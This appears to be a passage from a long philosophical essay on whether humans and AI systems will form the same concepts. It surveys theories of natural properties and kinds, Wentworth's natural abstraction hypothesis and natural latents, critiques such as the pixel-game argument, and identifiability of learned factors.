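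Defining similarity in terms of naturalness, rather than the reverse, runs into trouble with quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the rule that two things are as dissimilar as the total naturalness of the properties that only one of them has. Suppose one triangle has three sides of 1 metre, a second has sides of 1, 1 and 1.01 metres, and a third has sides of 1, 1 and 1.1 metres. Being equilateral is a highly natural property, and having one side 1.01 times as long as the others is not. The rule may therefore make the first two triangles less alike than the last two, although nobody could tell the first two apart by eye. Mass raises the problem of infinitely many ranges again. The rule could avoid it by treating only a few ranges as natural, but that seems to require favouring some unit, such as kilograms over pounds.

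Similarity also depends on context. Dorr and Hawthorne ask whether Bill Clinton is more similar to Albert Einstein than to Fred Astaire, and find it too arbitrary to suppose that the question has a definite answer, even when a philosopher asks it with every respect of similarity in play. One of the weaker claims they offer the realist instead is that the more natural a property is, the more unusual a context must be for things that differ in it to count as very similar. This seems to me the most defensible link between naturalness and similarity. It allows the pilot and the passenger to sort the same bags differently, while explaining why neither sorts them by a property like grue. But it would give humans and AI only a common stock of features, which they could still weight differently.

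### From particles to fruit

Even if physics supplies a short list of perfectly natural properties, nothing on that list groups an orange with a lemon rather than with a cucumber. All three consist of electrons and quarks, and the electrons in the orange have the same charge as those in the cucumber. Dorr and Hawthorne note that Lewis took seriously the idea that only point-sized things have perfectly natural properties of their own, in which case a table and a chair would have none in common.

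The fruit differ in how their particles are arranged, so Lewis could say that "citrus" is natural to some degree because it can be defined in terms of particles. But the definition would be extremely long and may even be infinite, a worry that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Sider. If "green" and "grue" both have only infinite definitions in the vocabulary of physics, then judging naturalness by length of definition makes them equally natural.

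The metaphysician Jonathan Schaffer (not the Schaffer of the conservation law) argues in "Two Conceptions of Sparse Properties" (2004) that the properties that make everyday things resemble one another, and that explain what they do, come from every level of science. Examples include being a citrus fruit, from botany, and being an acid, from chemistry. On his view these are as real as charge, and they don't have to be defined in terms of particles to count. As Dorr and Hawthorne observe, this fits less well with the demand that the privileged properties be independent of one another, since the facts of chemistry presumably follow from those of physics. That matters little for similarity, because a list with no redundancy is useful for describing the universe economically but isn't needed for judging how alike two things are.

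Schaffer's version gives much more support to the hope that humans and AI will share everyday concepts. But humans developed botany and psychology starting from what they could see and cared about, so a realist who accepts Schaffer's version has to explain why another kind of inquirer would end up with the same sciences. Lewis could avoid this question because he relied on physics.

### Quine's innate spacing

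In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued that a child who learns "yellow" from a few examples must already find some things more alike than others, or it could not generalize to new cases. He concluded that everyone is born with a spacing of qualities, a rough similarity structure. Because we are born with much the same spacing, we can learn words from one another.

Quine used natural selection to explain why our inborn sense of similarity suits the world. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to expect the wrong things tended to leave fewer descendants. He did not think the fit was perfect. Colour strongly affects which things seem similar to us, presumably because it helped our ancestors find food, but it matters little to most of physics. Science then revises our standards of similarity. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists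 have learned that it is more closely related to the kangaroo.

Selection cannot have favoured "green" over "grue" on the evidence alone, because before the date in the definition, a creature that expected grue things would have eaten just as well. Quine was willing to rely on biology here, as he would anywhere else, and did not claim to justify induction from scratch. But an animal that sorted things by grue would have to keep track of the date, and it would gain nothing by doing so.

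Quine's account predicts that a learner with a different history will start with different standards of similarity. Training shapes a neural network somewhat as natural selection shapes a species, by keeping whatever reduces error on the task. There is no reason to expect a network to treat red things as similar just because apes once looked for fruit, unless its task involves matching human judgements or captions.

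Inquiry could still bring the two learners together later, since both might discover, for example, that marsupial mice are related to kangaroos. But this convergence is awkward for alignment, because a learner that is further ahead in revising its spacing will be further from the human spacing. Quine also thought that a mature science stops needing a general notion of similarity. Chemists can compare molecules by matching their atoms, and biologists can compare animals by ancestry. At the end of inquiry, humans and machines would share a set of theories, each with its own measure of likeness, and perhaps no overall similarity structure.

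### Clusters and cross-cutting kinds

In the 1980s and 1990s, Richard Boyd developed an account of why some groupings support prediction even though no single property defines them. Robins tend to share a song, a shape, a diet and a colour. A robin may lack any one of these, but the properties usually occur together because robins interbreed, inherit genes from common ancestors and develop in similar ways. These causes make it safe to infer from a bird's song what its eggs will look like. Boyd called such groupings homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the processes that hold a body's temperature steady.

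The mechanism matters because without it every collection of things would count as a cluster, since on the abundant view even a miscellaneous collection shares infinitely many properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, referring to Boyd, suggests a version in which a natural kind must match several properties that are already fairly natural, and that the laws of nature correlate without making them strictly equivalent. This version cannot replace Lewis's distinction because it relies on it. Boyd's appeal to causes does more to separate kinds from arbitrary collections, because interbreeding links robins to one another and nothing comparable links an arbitrary set of robins, spoons and clouds.

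But mechanisms that make features occur together are very common. Pictures from one camera share a pattern of grain, a slight tint and a few dead pixels because one sensor produced them all. They form a cluster in Boyd's sense, and someone who has seen the grain can predict the dead pixels. Pictures of citrus fruit also form a cluster, because the biology of citrus trees makes the fruit's colours and textures go together. So in the example of the four photographs, Boyd's account supports both the machine's sorting and the person's. Boyd himself tied kinds to the inferences that a particular discipline needs to make, which allows both sortings.

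John Dupré, who defended what he called promiscuous realism in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), welcomed this result. He held that many cross-cutting classifications of the same things pick out real divisions, and that none is privileged over all the rest. Which one to use depends on what the classifier wants to do. Garlic and onions belong to the same genus, but a cook needs to distinguish them because of a real difference in their chemistry.

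The two philosophers' accounts give almost the same prediction about chemical elements. Every gold atom has 79 protons, so a neutral one has 79 electrons, which explains how gold reacts and much of its colour. A pluralist can point out that chemists and nuclear engineers sort uranium differently, because uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction and uranium-238 doesn't. But the engineers' groups are subdivisions of the chemists'. A machine that learned enough about matter would have a use for both ways of sorting.

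Species leave more room for disagreement. Boyd can say that a species is a cluster with fuzzy edges, and that different mechanisms hold different species together. Dupré can reply that biologists themselves classify organisms by interbreeding, ancestry or ecological role, and that these criteria give different groupings. The interbreeding criterion doesn't apply to bacteria, which reproduce without mating. An AI trained on genomes might sort animals mostly by ancestry while one trained on photographs sorted them by looks, and each grouping could reflect something real. The two would probably agree on robins, because robins that look alike also share recent ancestors, but they might disagree on marsupial mice, which look like other mice but are more closely related to kangaroos.

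The two accounts differ most clearly over "harm". In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Boyd proposed that moral goodness is a homeostatic cluster. The things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life, tend to support one another. The proposal can be extended to harm, since injury leads to pain, lost work and dependence on others, each of which makes further injury more likely. Tracking this pattern would help a machine predict people, whatever its values. But the cluster has many borderline cases. A vaccination hurts but prevents disease, and a betrayal that nobody ever discovers may have none of the usual effects. On Dupré's view, a doctor, a judge and an insurer can each legitimately draw the line in a different place, and people in the same profession still argue about it. An AI with no human purposes would have no particular reason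 to draw the line where any of them do.

### Concepts as convex regions

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors described natural concepts geometrically. Possible objects are points, distances between points represent dissimilarity, and concepts are regions. *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World* (Scholz 2025) describes how researchers usually build such a space. They ask people how alike pairs of items are, place the items so that the distances match the answers as closely as possible, and then try to interpret the axes. For colours, the axes turn out to be saturation, brightness and hue, which runs in a circle.

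Gärdenfors proposed that a natural concept is a convex region, one that contains every point lying between any two of its points. Red is natural by this test because anything between two reds is red. "Red or green" is not, because yellow lies between them on the color circle. Blumson (2019), in *Naturalness and Convex Class Nominalism*, finds this an improvement on Armstrong's blanket ban on disjunctions, since it counts "red or orange" as natural but not "red or green". The account also explains why a limited mind would want such concepts, since it can store one typical example of each and assign every new item to the nearest example. With ordinary straight-line distances, the resulting regions are always convex.

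However, whether a concept is convex depends on the space. When "first" and "white" are the features that count, duck B lies between A and C, so "matched", which applies only to A and C, is not convex. When "first" and "matched" count, C lies between A and B, so "white", which applies only to A and B, is not convex. Similarly, red and violet light are at opposite ends of the spectrum if distance is difference in wavelength, but they are close together on the circle of hues that people perceive. A machine that measured wavelengths and a person who looked at colours could therefore have different concepts, each convex in its own space.

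A realist might hope to fix the distances by counting the natural properties that two things do not share, and then to use those distances to say which properties are natural. That sounds merely circular. Blumson proves that it is much worse. Suppose b lies between a and c. In a space of distances d, this means that going from a to c by way of b adds nothing:

d(a, b) + d(b, c) = d(a, c).

The class whose only member is b is convex, because nothing else lies between b and itself. So by Gärdenfors's test, taken as both necessary and sufficient, belonging to that class is a natural property. This property separates b from both a and c, but it does not separate a from c. It therefore adds two to the distance from a to c through b and nothing to the direct distance. Every other property adds at least as much to the distance through b as to the direct distance. The distance through b is then greater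 by at least two, so b does not lie between a and c after all.

Since b could have been anything, nothing lies between any two other things. Every class is then convex, because there is nothing between its members that it could leave out, and so every property is natural. With the four fruit, all sixteen classes would count as natural and each pair would differ on eight of them. The lemon would be as far from the orange as the cucumber is, which is the ugly duckling theorem again. Blumson shows that measuring distance by the proportion of properties not shared, instead of the number, gives the same result.

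Gärdenfors can reply that the class containing only b need not be natural, because he treated convexity as necessary for naturalness but perhaps not sufficient. But that class may be what results from combining all of b's natural properties, so the theory would have to give up the attractive principle that "bright and red" is natural if "bright" and "red" each are. Blumson prefers to start from dissimilarity and define naturalness in terms of it. I think he is right, but then convexity cannot explain where the distances come from. Gärdenfors took his distances mostly from psychology and set aside whether things are similar independently of any mind. Scholz describes Gärdenfors's position as a kind of evolutionary pragmatism, on which our concepts serve practical interests such as survival in a world that resists what we do. On that view, two learners with similar bodies and needs would have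 the same regions, but there is less reason to expect a machine to share them.

### Even temperature may involve a choice

For a grouping that owes nothing to human interests, realists often turn to thermodynamics. A box of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, yet its energy, its volume and the number of its particles are enough to predict almost everything about its later large-scale behaviour. Critics answer that physicists have made choices even here. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy is

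S = k log W,

where k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same on a large scale. But positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, a physicist divides the possibilities into small cells and counts the cells. This is coarse-graining, and classical mechanics does not say how large the cells should be. If the physicist follows the exact probabilities instead, the entropy of an isolated gas never changes. It rises only in the coarse-grained description. Temperature raises a further difficulty, because a gas of molecules and a box full of radiation can be equally hot although they have quite different constituents.

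The size of the cells matters little. If a physicist cuts every cell into m equal pieces, W becomes mW, and the entropy of every state goes up by the same amount, k log m. This shifts the zero point of entropy but leaves differences in entropy the same. The temperature also stays the same, because it depends on how entropy changes with energy. The gas and the radiation have no constituents in common, but they are alike in an important way, because no net heat flows between them when they are in contact.

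The choice of large-scale variables is a more serious issue. One could describe a gas by whether a certain thousand molecules are in the left half of the box. But collisions soon mix those molecules throughout the box, whereas the energy of an isolated gas stays constant. The best realist reply is that the dynamics of the gas, not human preferences, make energy a good predictor and the location of those molecules a useless one. The dynamics also provide the kind of relation that the ugly duckling theorem shows is needed, since they distinguish some groupings of states from others without relying on anyone's vocabulary.

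Even with this reply, the critics are still partly right. Suppose someone removes a partition between two isotopes of neon. A physicist who cannot tell the isotopes apart will find no change in entropy, but one who can will find an increase, and can calculate the least work needed to separate them again. Both make correct predictions for the experiments they can perform. Which variables are worth having therefore depends on a learner's instruments and timescale. A learner fast enough to follow each collision, for example, could use details that disappear before a thermometer responds. But once the instruments and timescale are fixed, the learner does not get to choose which variables are worth having.

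### Which concepts realism would make common

Almost every version of realism that applies above the level of particles thus gives some role to a learner's abilities and purposes. Agreement among AI systems will not settle which version is right. *Reality and Practice* accepts the convergence that Huh and colleagues reported, but argues that their Platonic language does not follow from their mathematics. The mathematics compares only relations among representations, and the endpoint it identifies is a statistic of which things occur together in the data, so it is compatible with Dupré's view as well.

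The realists come closest to agreeing about electrons and chemical elements. Lewis, Schaffer, Boyd and even Dupré would all expect a sufficiently able inquirer to have a use for the concept of gold, provided it could do more than observe. Not all of them would expect it to agree with us about how similar gold is to silver. Atomic number, density, price and colour each give a different answer, and a real division between gold and everything else doesn't determine how to combine them. This kind of realism therefore supports shared categories much better than a shared pattern of similarities between them.

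On Schaffer's and Boyd's accounts, humans and machines should form concepts like robin and lemon if they both need to predict what living things do and have senses that pick up the relevant clusters. But the machine could also form other, equally real concepts and rely on those. Colours are a less hopeful case. If human eyes and our ancestors' diet shaped our colour concepts, a machine will share them only by learning them from us or by having similar eyes and needs.

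Whether nature privileges the concept of harm depends on which realist is right. If Boyd is right, a machine that understands people will identify the central cases of harm without help, because injury, fear and poverty cause one another. But it could learn all of that and still have no reason to classify an undiscovered betrayal as harm.

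## Arguments that capable learners will form the same abstractions

John Wentworth expects different minds to form similar concepts because most details stop mattering a short distance away, and learners care mainly about things that are some distance away. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, explain this with the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse has to predict where the cat will go, so it benefits from tracking the cat's position and direction, as would a dog or a robot in its place. Tracking each hair on the cat's back wouldn't help, because air currents and other small disturbances soon outweigh the effect of any one hair. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis rests on this loss of detail over distance rather than on Lewis's list of natural properties.

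### Information that stays relevant far away

Wentworth defines an abstraction of one part of the world as the information about it that stays relevant to parts far away. For example, if the air in a sealed room is at equilibrium, and we already know the room's size and the amount of air in it, then temperature is almost the only thing about the air by the door that helps us predict the air by the window.

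In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth described a general result of this kind, the telephone theorem. It concerns a series of nested boundaries around some part of the world, where any influence from inside has to cross each boundary in turn. A later boundary cannot carry more information about the centre than an earlier one, so the amount falls or stays level at each step. Since it cannot fall below zero, the losses must eventually shrink towards nothing. Whatever information is left after many boundaries therefore passes from each to the next almost perfectly. In a gas, the information that remains is about conserved quantities such as energy.

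Wentworth draws his boundaries in a causal graph, a diagram of what directly influences what, so "far away" need not mean distant in space. A tree's DNA is hidden inside its cells, but millions of related trees inherited nearly the same sequence, so anyone who reads it learns something about trees on the other side of the world.

The full hypothesis adds that a wide range of minds will converge on these abstractions and that humans mostly use them already. Chan, Lang and Jenner warn against conflating this claim about minds with the mathematical account of what minds converge on, since either could be true without the other. Wentworth supports the claim about minds by pointing to how quickly babies learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and a learner that considered every way of sorting them equally likely would need about that many examples to learn "apple". Babies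 need only one or two, so they must start with strong preferences for some groupings over others. But these preferences could come from the kind of brain babies share with their parents, as Quine thought, rather than from anything a machine would also find.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose a learner divides its observations into parts, X₁ to Xₙ. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

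1. Mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent. Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the others.
2. Redundancy: if we remove any one part, the parts that remain still reveal Λ.

*Natural Latents: The Math* requires, roughly, that the remaining parts still reveal Λ when any one part is removed. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) requires more, that each part reveal Λ by itself. With only two parts, the two requirements are the same, because removing one part leaves only the other.

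The temperature of a gas in a fixed container meets both conditions if the parts are two well-separated chunks of the gas. We can measure the temperature from either chunk, and once we know it, knowing the molecules in one chunk doesn't help us predict those in the other. Whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant but does not mediate, because we could still learn more about how hot one chunk is by measuring the other. A complete list of the molecules in one chunk does mediate, but it isn't redundant because we can't work it out from the other chunk. So a natural latent has to contain all the information that the parts share and no other information.

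Many systems have no natural latent. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias twice, the flips are independent given the bias, but a single flip gives very little information about it. With two batches of a thousand flips, either batch is enough to estimate the bias fairly precisely, so the bias comes close to being a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that two parts of a system have an exact natural latent only if some function of the first part always equals some function of the second, and the parts are independent given that shared value.

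### A guarantee of translation

Wentworth and Lorell then ask when a concept in one mind must have a translation in another. Two learners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to the observations X₁ and X₂ and agree on how to divide the observations into these two parts. Each has a latent that mediates between the two parts, but Bob's can otherwise be anything. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

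To prove the "if" part, suppose that Alice can compute her latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. Alice's latent can be computed from either, so it is independent of itself and must be constant for that value of Bob's latent. Her latent is therefore a function of his.

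For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. He could also use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of whichever latent Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem survives small failures of either condition. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a three-line proof of a bound, which in the present case reads

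H(A | B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | B) + H(A | X₁) + H(A | X₂).

Here A and B are Alice's and Bob's latents, H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B, and I(X₁; X₂ | B) is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given B. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it a thousand times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. Knowing the second batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

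The camera machine from the fruit example shows what such a guarantee does and does not cover. Suppose that either half of a photograph is enough to identify both the fruit and the camera, and that the two halves have nothing else in common. The machine's natural latent over the two halves is then the pair "fruit and camera". A person, who cannot see the grain, has "fruit" as a natural latent over what is visible. Given the machine's pair, the visible halves are also independent, so the theorem applies and the person's concept is a function of the machine's. This matches the machine's perfect score on linear prediction. It is also compatible with the machine's low scores on RSA and CKA, because the theorem does not restrict how heavily the machine weighs the grain.

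If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they are the same variable under different labels. This doesn't guarantee a shared similarity structure, because a relabelling can put 20°C next to 90°C and far from 21°C without affecting either condition. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate a related problem with a rotating gear. The gear's speed and temperature can be determined from any patch of it, but so can a weighted sum of the two. The hypothesis therefore depends on a further claim, which the translation theorem does not establish, that minds use a nearly discrete set of abstractions that includes speed and temperature but not their mixtures.

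One could try to measure the distance between two values of the latent by how easily the observations distinguish them. With an exact natural latent, each part reveals the value with certainty, so every pair of values is equally easy to tell apart. This repeats Watanabe's result that all pairs are equally similar. Only approximate natural latents make some pairs harder to tell apart than others. For example, a thousand coin flips rarely distinguish a bias of 0.50 from one of 0.51 but easily distinguish 0.50 from 0.90.

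The theorem also does not show that Bob thinks in terms of Alice's concept, or that anyone could find it in his model. His latent might be a complete record of X₁, and extracting hers from it might take enormous effort. Wentworth said in the AXRP interview that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and still perform perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect better. A system that can pass only limited information from one stage to the next will tend to keep the smallest variable that mediates, and a system with unreliable inputs will tend to track information that many of them reveal. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is a theorem about what learners do.

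The theorem assumes that both learners agree exactly on the probabilities of the observations, which is a more serious gap when comparing people with a much stronger AI. But they only need to agree on the two parts in question, so the assumption may hold for gases and fruit long after the AI has become much better at predicting other things, such as markets.

A looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent is easier to look for. Each part must carry all the available information about the latent, but that information need not determine the latent's value. The same researchers posted *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in August 2025, shortly before their paper. The post notes that one can test for a stochastic natural latent in a dataset by searching for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Its proof that a deterministic natural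 latent exists whenever a stochastic one does had a flaw, and *Redux* (August 2026) offers a new proof.

### Two bits and three ducks

Natural latents seem to escape the ugly duckling theorem because they use only probabilities, which do not depend on anyone's vocabulary. We can test this on a world of two bits that always agree and are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Probability | First bit | Second bit | Do they differ? |
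|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | no |

If the parts are the first bit and the second bit, their common value is a natural latent. Either bit reveals it, and once we know it, neither bit gives any further information about the other.

We can also describe the same world by the first bit and whether the two bits differ. This loses no information, because these two facts determine the second bit. But the bits never differ, so knowing whether they differ tells us nothing. Since a natural latent has to be recoverable from each part, the only natural latent under this description is a constant, and the bits' common value no longer qualifies as an abstraction.

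This is the step that replaced "white" with "matched" in the duck example, where "matched" meant "first if and only if white". Milder changes, such as swapping 0 and 1 in the second bit or storing a patch of gas in a bizarre code, leave the natural latent the same, because independence in information theory does not depend on what we call the values. The natural latent therefore depends on how a learner divides the world into parts, but not on how it encodes each part. Without any division, the two-bit world has only two equally likely states, and groupings of states differ only in how often they occur.

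### What could justify the cut

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Alice and Bob must agree on the cut, and a review posted under *Natural Latents: The Math* lists among the work's limits that it is unclear how to separate such parts out of a general stream of data. Choosing whichever cut gives the simplest abstractions would not work, because the second description of the two bits has an empty summary, which is the simplest possible. Wentworth's slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, describe it as an empirical finding that we can pick chunks whose summaries have few dimensions. This is an important fact about the world if we already have another reason to choose those chunks.

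Physical space offers a better answer. If the two bits are in boxes a mile apart, a learner can read either one by opening a box, but it can find out whether they differ only if something travels between the boxes. Things in our universe act directly only on their neighbours, and this is true for every learner, whatever words it starts with. Time works similarly. A pond in April and the same pond in July have different ripples but many of the same animals, so a natural latent between the two would contain information about the animals but not the ripples.

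The positions of molecules in a gas don't determine how large the parts should be, but learners don't have to agree exactly on how to divide it. Any division into fairly large, well-separated chunks gives the same latent. The chunks must be large because the temperature can't be inferred from a single molecule, and separated because chunks that touch share details unrelated to temperature. Similarly, if a loaded die is rolled a thousand times, it hardly matters how the rolls are split into two halves, because five hundred rolls are enough to show how the die is loaded, while a single roll is not.

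The mathematics is more secure for temperature than for everyday concepts, which are the ones people would most like an AI to share. Nobody can recognise a dog from one atom, so the requirement that every part reveal the latent fails if the parts are atoms. The weaker requirement, that all the atoms but one reveal it, is far too easy to meet. A reply under *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suggests asking whether most random samples of 2 percent of the atoms are enough, but explains that the obvious version of this test also fails, because a message can be spread over many pieces so that any 2 percent of them reveal it and any smaller set reveals nothing.

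Causation does not seem to give an independent reason to prefer one cut over another. If Alice flips the second bit, she changes whether the bits differ and leaves the first bit alone. To change the first bit without changing whether they differ, she has to flip both. Interventions thus favour the original description, but only because her hand reaches one bit at a time, which is again a fact about space. There is also some choice about the direction in which to draw causal boundaries. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Wentworth for AXRP, imagined a house with one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another that broadcasts the residents' heart rates. Wentworth agreed that boundaries drawn along one beam can give a different abstraction from boundaries drawn along the other.

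The senses divide up the world before any learning begins, and they divide it differently for humans and machines. A person gets the look, smell and weight of a lemon separately, while an image network gets a grid of pixels and a language model gets a string of text. If each learner relies on the division its own senses provide, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will form the same abstractions. It might if they all work back from their senses to objects in space. People did this with X-rays and radio waves, but they needed instruments and several centuries of physics.

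### The pixel game

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues the opposite, that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. Its main example is a game on a 6 by 6 board of squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square it is on. After a million moves, the player scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half, and the next game starts from a random board.

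A program with no length limit could play perfectly by listing a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares. A program that had to be short would group the squares into "top half" and "bottom half". So two systems that see the same board and have the same goal can form different abstractions because only one of them has to save memory. If both had to save memory, but one scored points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the 4-by-4 centre, that one would learn "rim" and "centre" instead of "top half" and "bottom half".

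The post adds cases in which the systems' senses or surroundings differ. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". The post concludes that two systems converge only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and selection pressures, and goals. With all four conditions, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form the same abstractions.

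The game is a weaker counterexample than it looks. If each square on the starting board is black or white at random, no square carries any information about another, and the board has only a trivial natural latent. Wentworth's theory therefore predicts that the players' goals, not the board, will determine whether they learn "top half" or "rim". Such a world has much of the symmetry in Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, whereas ours is full of objects whose parts carry information about one another. One commenter proposed putting both players on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, and a capable player would learn all four concepts, including the two its own goal doesn't involve.

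Wentworth replied in the comments that, of the four conditions, systems only need to share most of their environment. They don't need similar senses, pressures or goals, although the more their senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. He said that a failure to converge across different goals would be one of the most canonical things to falsify the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward fairly general capabilities and the systems achieve them. A narrow system may use only some of the natural abstractions, but a general one needs nearly all of them, because without them it would either get things wrong or need an enormous amount of computation, such as simulating everything at the level of quantum physics.

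This makes the hypothesis much stronger than the trivial version, and easier to test. But the test requires a measure of generality that does not refer to natural abstractions. If a system counts as fully general only once it can use them all, then every fully general system converges by definition. Being able to learn a concept is also different from forming it unprompted. Humans can understand the dance honeybees use to signal the distance to flowers, but it took years of study by people who had set out to understand bees. An AI with the same relation to human concepts could interpret our instructions if it tried, but might not use our concepts when generalising on its own.

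According to the post, another researcher, Alex Altair, suggested a middle position: perhaps small changes in a system's goals change its abstractions only minimally, and a large change in abstractions requires vastly different goals. This would give a precise meaning to "a wide variety of minds", but it would first need a way to measure the distance between two goals and between two sets of abstractions.

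### Convergence as biologists use the word

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) applies the idea of convergent evolution to concepts. It proposes that learners converge on abstractions when they face similar data and similar pressures and have a limited range of solutions, and that this convergence can be both widespread and fragile. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved much the same shape from very different ancestors because they all had to move fast through water without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but look quite different, because the shark's shape depends on a backbone and squid have none.

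Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Computation always takes resources, so every learner has reason to compress. An exact description of an apple would need about 10^25 numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are enough for most purposes. According to the post, even aliens should therefore have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they lived at our scale, roughly a millimetre to a kilometre, they would probably also have concepts of solids, liquids and containers. They would be likely to develop concepts of chairs, money and promises only if they studied the Earth or learned from human data.

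These predictions overlap heavily with Wentworth's, but the two accounts differ on what convergence would show. If similar learners agree, the cause may lie in the world or in what the learners have in common, and their agreement alone is not enough to establish which. The post accepts natural latents as one important source of convergence, where the world supplies a stable summary. It denies that they determine which abstractions a given learner will use, or whether those abstractions would survive a change of architecture or objective. It cites image classifiers whose categories match human ones on ordinary photographs but stop matching after slight, deliberate changes to the image.

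The post's main concern is the concept of goodness. Some people believe that training has given certain models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If it is natural, it should hold up when a powerful system relies on it. If it only resembles ours under present training conditions, strong optimization could expose the differences, much as those altered images do. One commenter, who otherwise defended natural abstractions, guessed that "good" is not one. Another suggested that only social primates converge on it, and that intelligent ants might lack it. A third answered that people have the concepts of complete egoism and complete altruism although their instincts fit neither, so a mind can have a moral concept without the matching motive. That seems right, and it limits what any convergence result could do for alignment, because an AI that shared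 our concept of good would understand what we were asking for but might still not be motivated to do it.

### Do clusters need a privileged space?

The comments on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* also include an argument that bears directly on Watanabe. One reader wrote that if concepts are clusters of similar things, then objective concepts require an objectively correct space in which to measure closeness. Colours that cluster tightly in one coordinate system may be scattered in another. For example, a nearly black red and a nearly black blue are close together if we record the amounts of red, green and blue light, but far apart if we record hue. On this view, the natural abstraction hypothesis requires a correct space, while the convergent abstraction hypothesis requires only that different minds happen to use similar ones.

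A defender of natural abstractions replied that the research considers every possible way of dividing the inputs into groups, together with the probability of each input, rather than looking for clusters in a space. To illustrate, the defender took dots from two overlapping clouds and applied a smooth, reversible distortion that left no visible clusters. The shortest description of the dots is still that each came from one of two sources, so one can work out fairly reliably which source each dot came from. Most further distortions would leave that concept intact.

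The illustration shows that a concept need not be a visible cluster, but we still have to privilege some descriptions over others. Another smooth, reversible distortion would turn the same dots into a single round cloud with no sign of two sources. "One cloud, distorted in this way" is also a correct description, and its only disadvantage is that the distortion takes longer to state. That length depends on the language, as did the weights Imafuku gave to programs. The set of all possible groupings is as symmetrical as Watanabe's set of all possible classes. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* similarly concedes that, in ordinary clustering, the data leave few candidates once the axes are fixed, but "choice of axes is still a separate degree of freedom". The commenter hoped that the important clusters would survive most choices of axes. Identifiability theorems address the same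 problem by specifying which restrictions on the distortion make the hidden sources recoverable.

Zack Davis, who has written at length about how to draw category boundaries, answers Watanabe while accepting that an agent must choose which properties to consider. In his account, the agent's values determine that choice. The categories then come from applying a clustering method to the things that actually exist, and the result depends on the world and not on the agent's values. Someone may not care about a duck's colour, but anyone who does care and redefines "white" to include the black duck is only cheating, because the new definition will not help them do anything with ducks. Davis suspected that a full reply to Watanabe would rest on our living in an orderly universe where some ways of learning have a real advantage, but said he could not explain this well.

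In the fruit example, Davis's answer works as long as elongation is the only property that matters. Any sensible method will put the orange with the lemon and the banana with the cucumber, whoever runs it. The answer works less well with two properties. The camera machine's numbers for elongation and grain produce clusters grouped by camera, but dividing the grain numbers by 100 produces clusters grouped by fruit. So the agent's values have to determine the scale of each property as well as which properties count. They also have to determine whether to use "first, white" or "first, matched". This is harder because anyone who cares about both the order and the colour of the ducks learns the same facts from either pair.

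Davis and Wentworth therefore expect agreement for different reasons. Davis thinks a machine will share our categories where it cares about the same properties as we do, in similar proportions, while Wentworth thinks a sufficiently general machine will need our categories whatever it cares about. If Wentworth is right, such a machine could sort the photographs both by fruit and by camera, but if asked for more pictures like the one of the orange, it would still have to decide which sorting to use.

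## Theorems on when learned representations must agree

A machine that learns from photographs of fruit receives only pixels and must infer that shape and camera are two of the things that vary. Statisticians call such a problem identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as a rotation of the whole representation. If the hidden factors behind data were identifiable, any two learners that found them would have to agree, but these factors are not identifiable without further assumptions.

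### Many factorings fit the same data

Suppose that pictures like the four in the fruit example are equally common.

| Photograph | Round | First camera | Round if and only if first camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | yes | yes | yes |
| Lemon | yes | no | no |
| Banana | no | yes | no |
| Cucumber | no | no | yes |

Shape and camera are then independent, since knowing one doesn't help us guess the other. A learner that looks for independent factors could settle on these two. But the feature in the last column is also independent of each of them. Any two of the three columns identify each photograph, and nothing in the data favours one pair over another.

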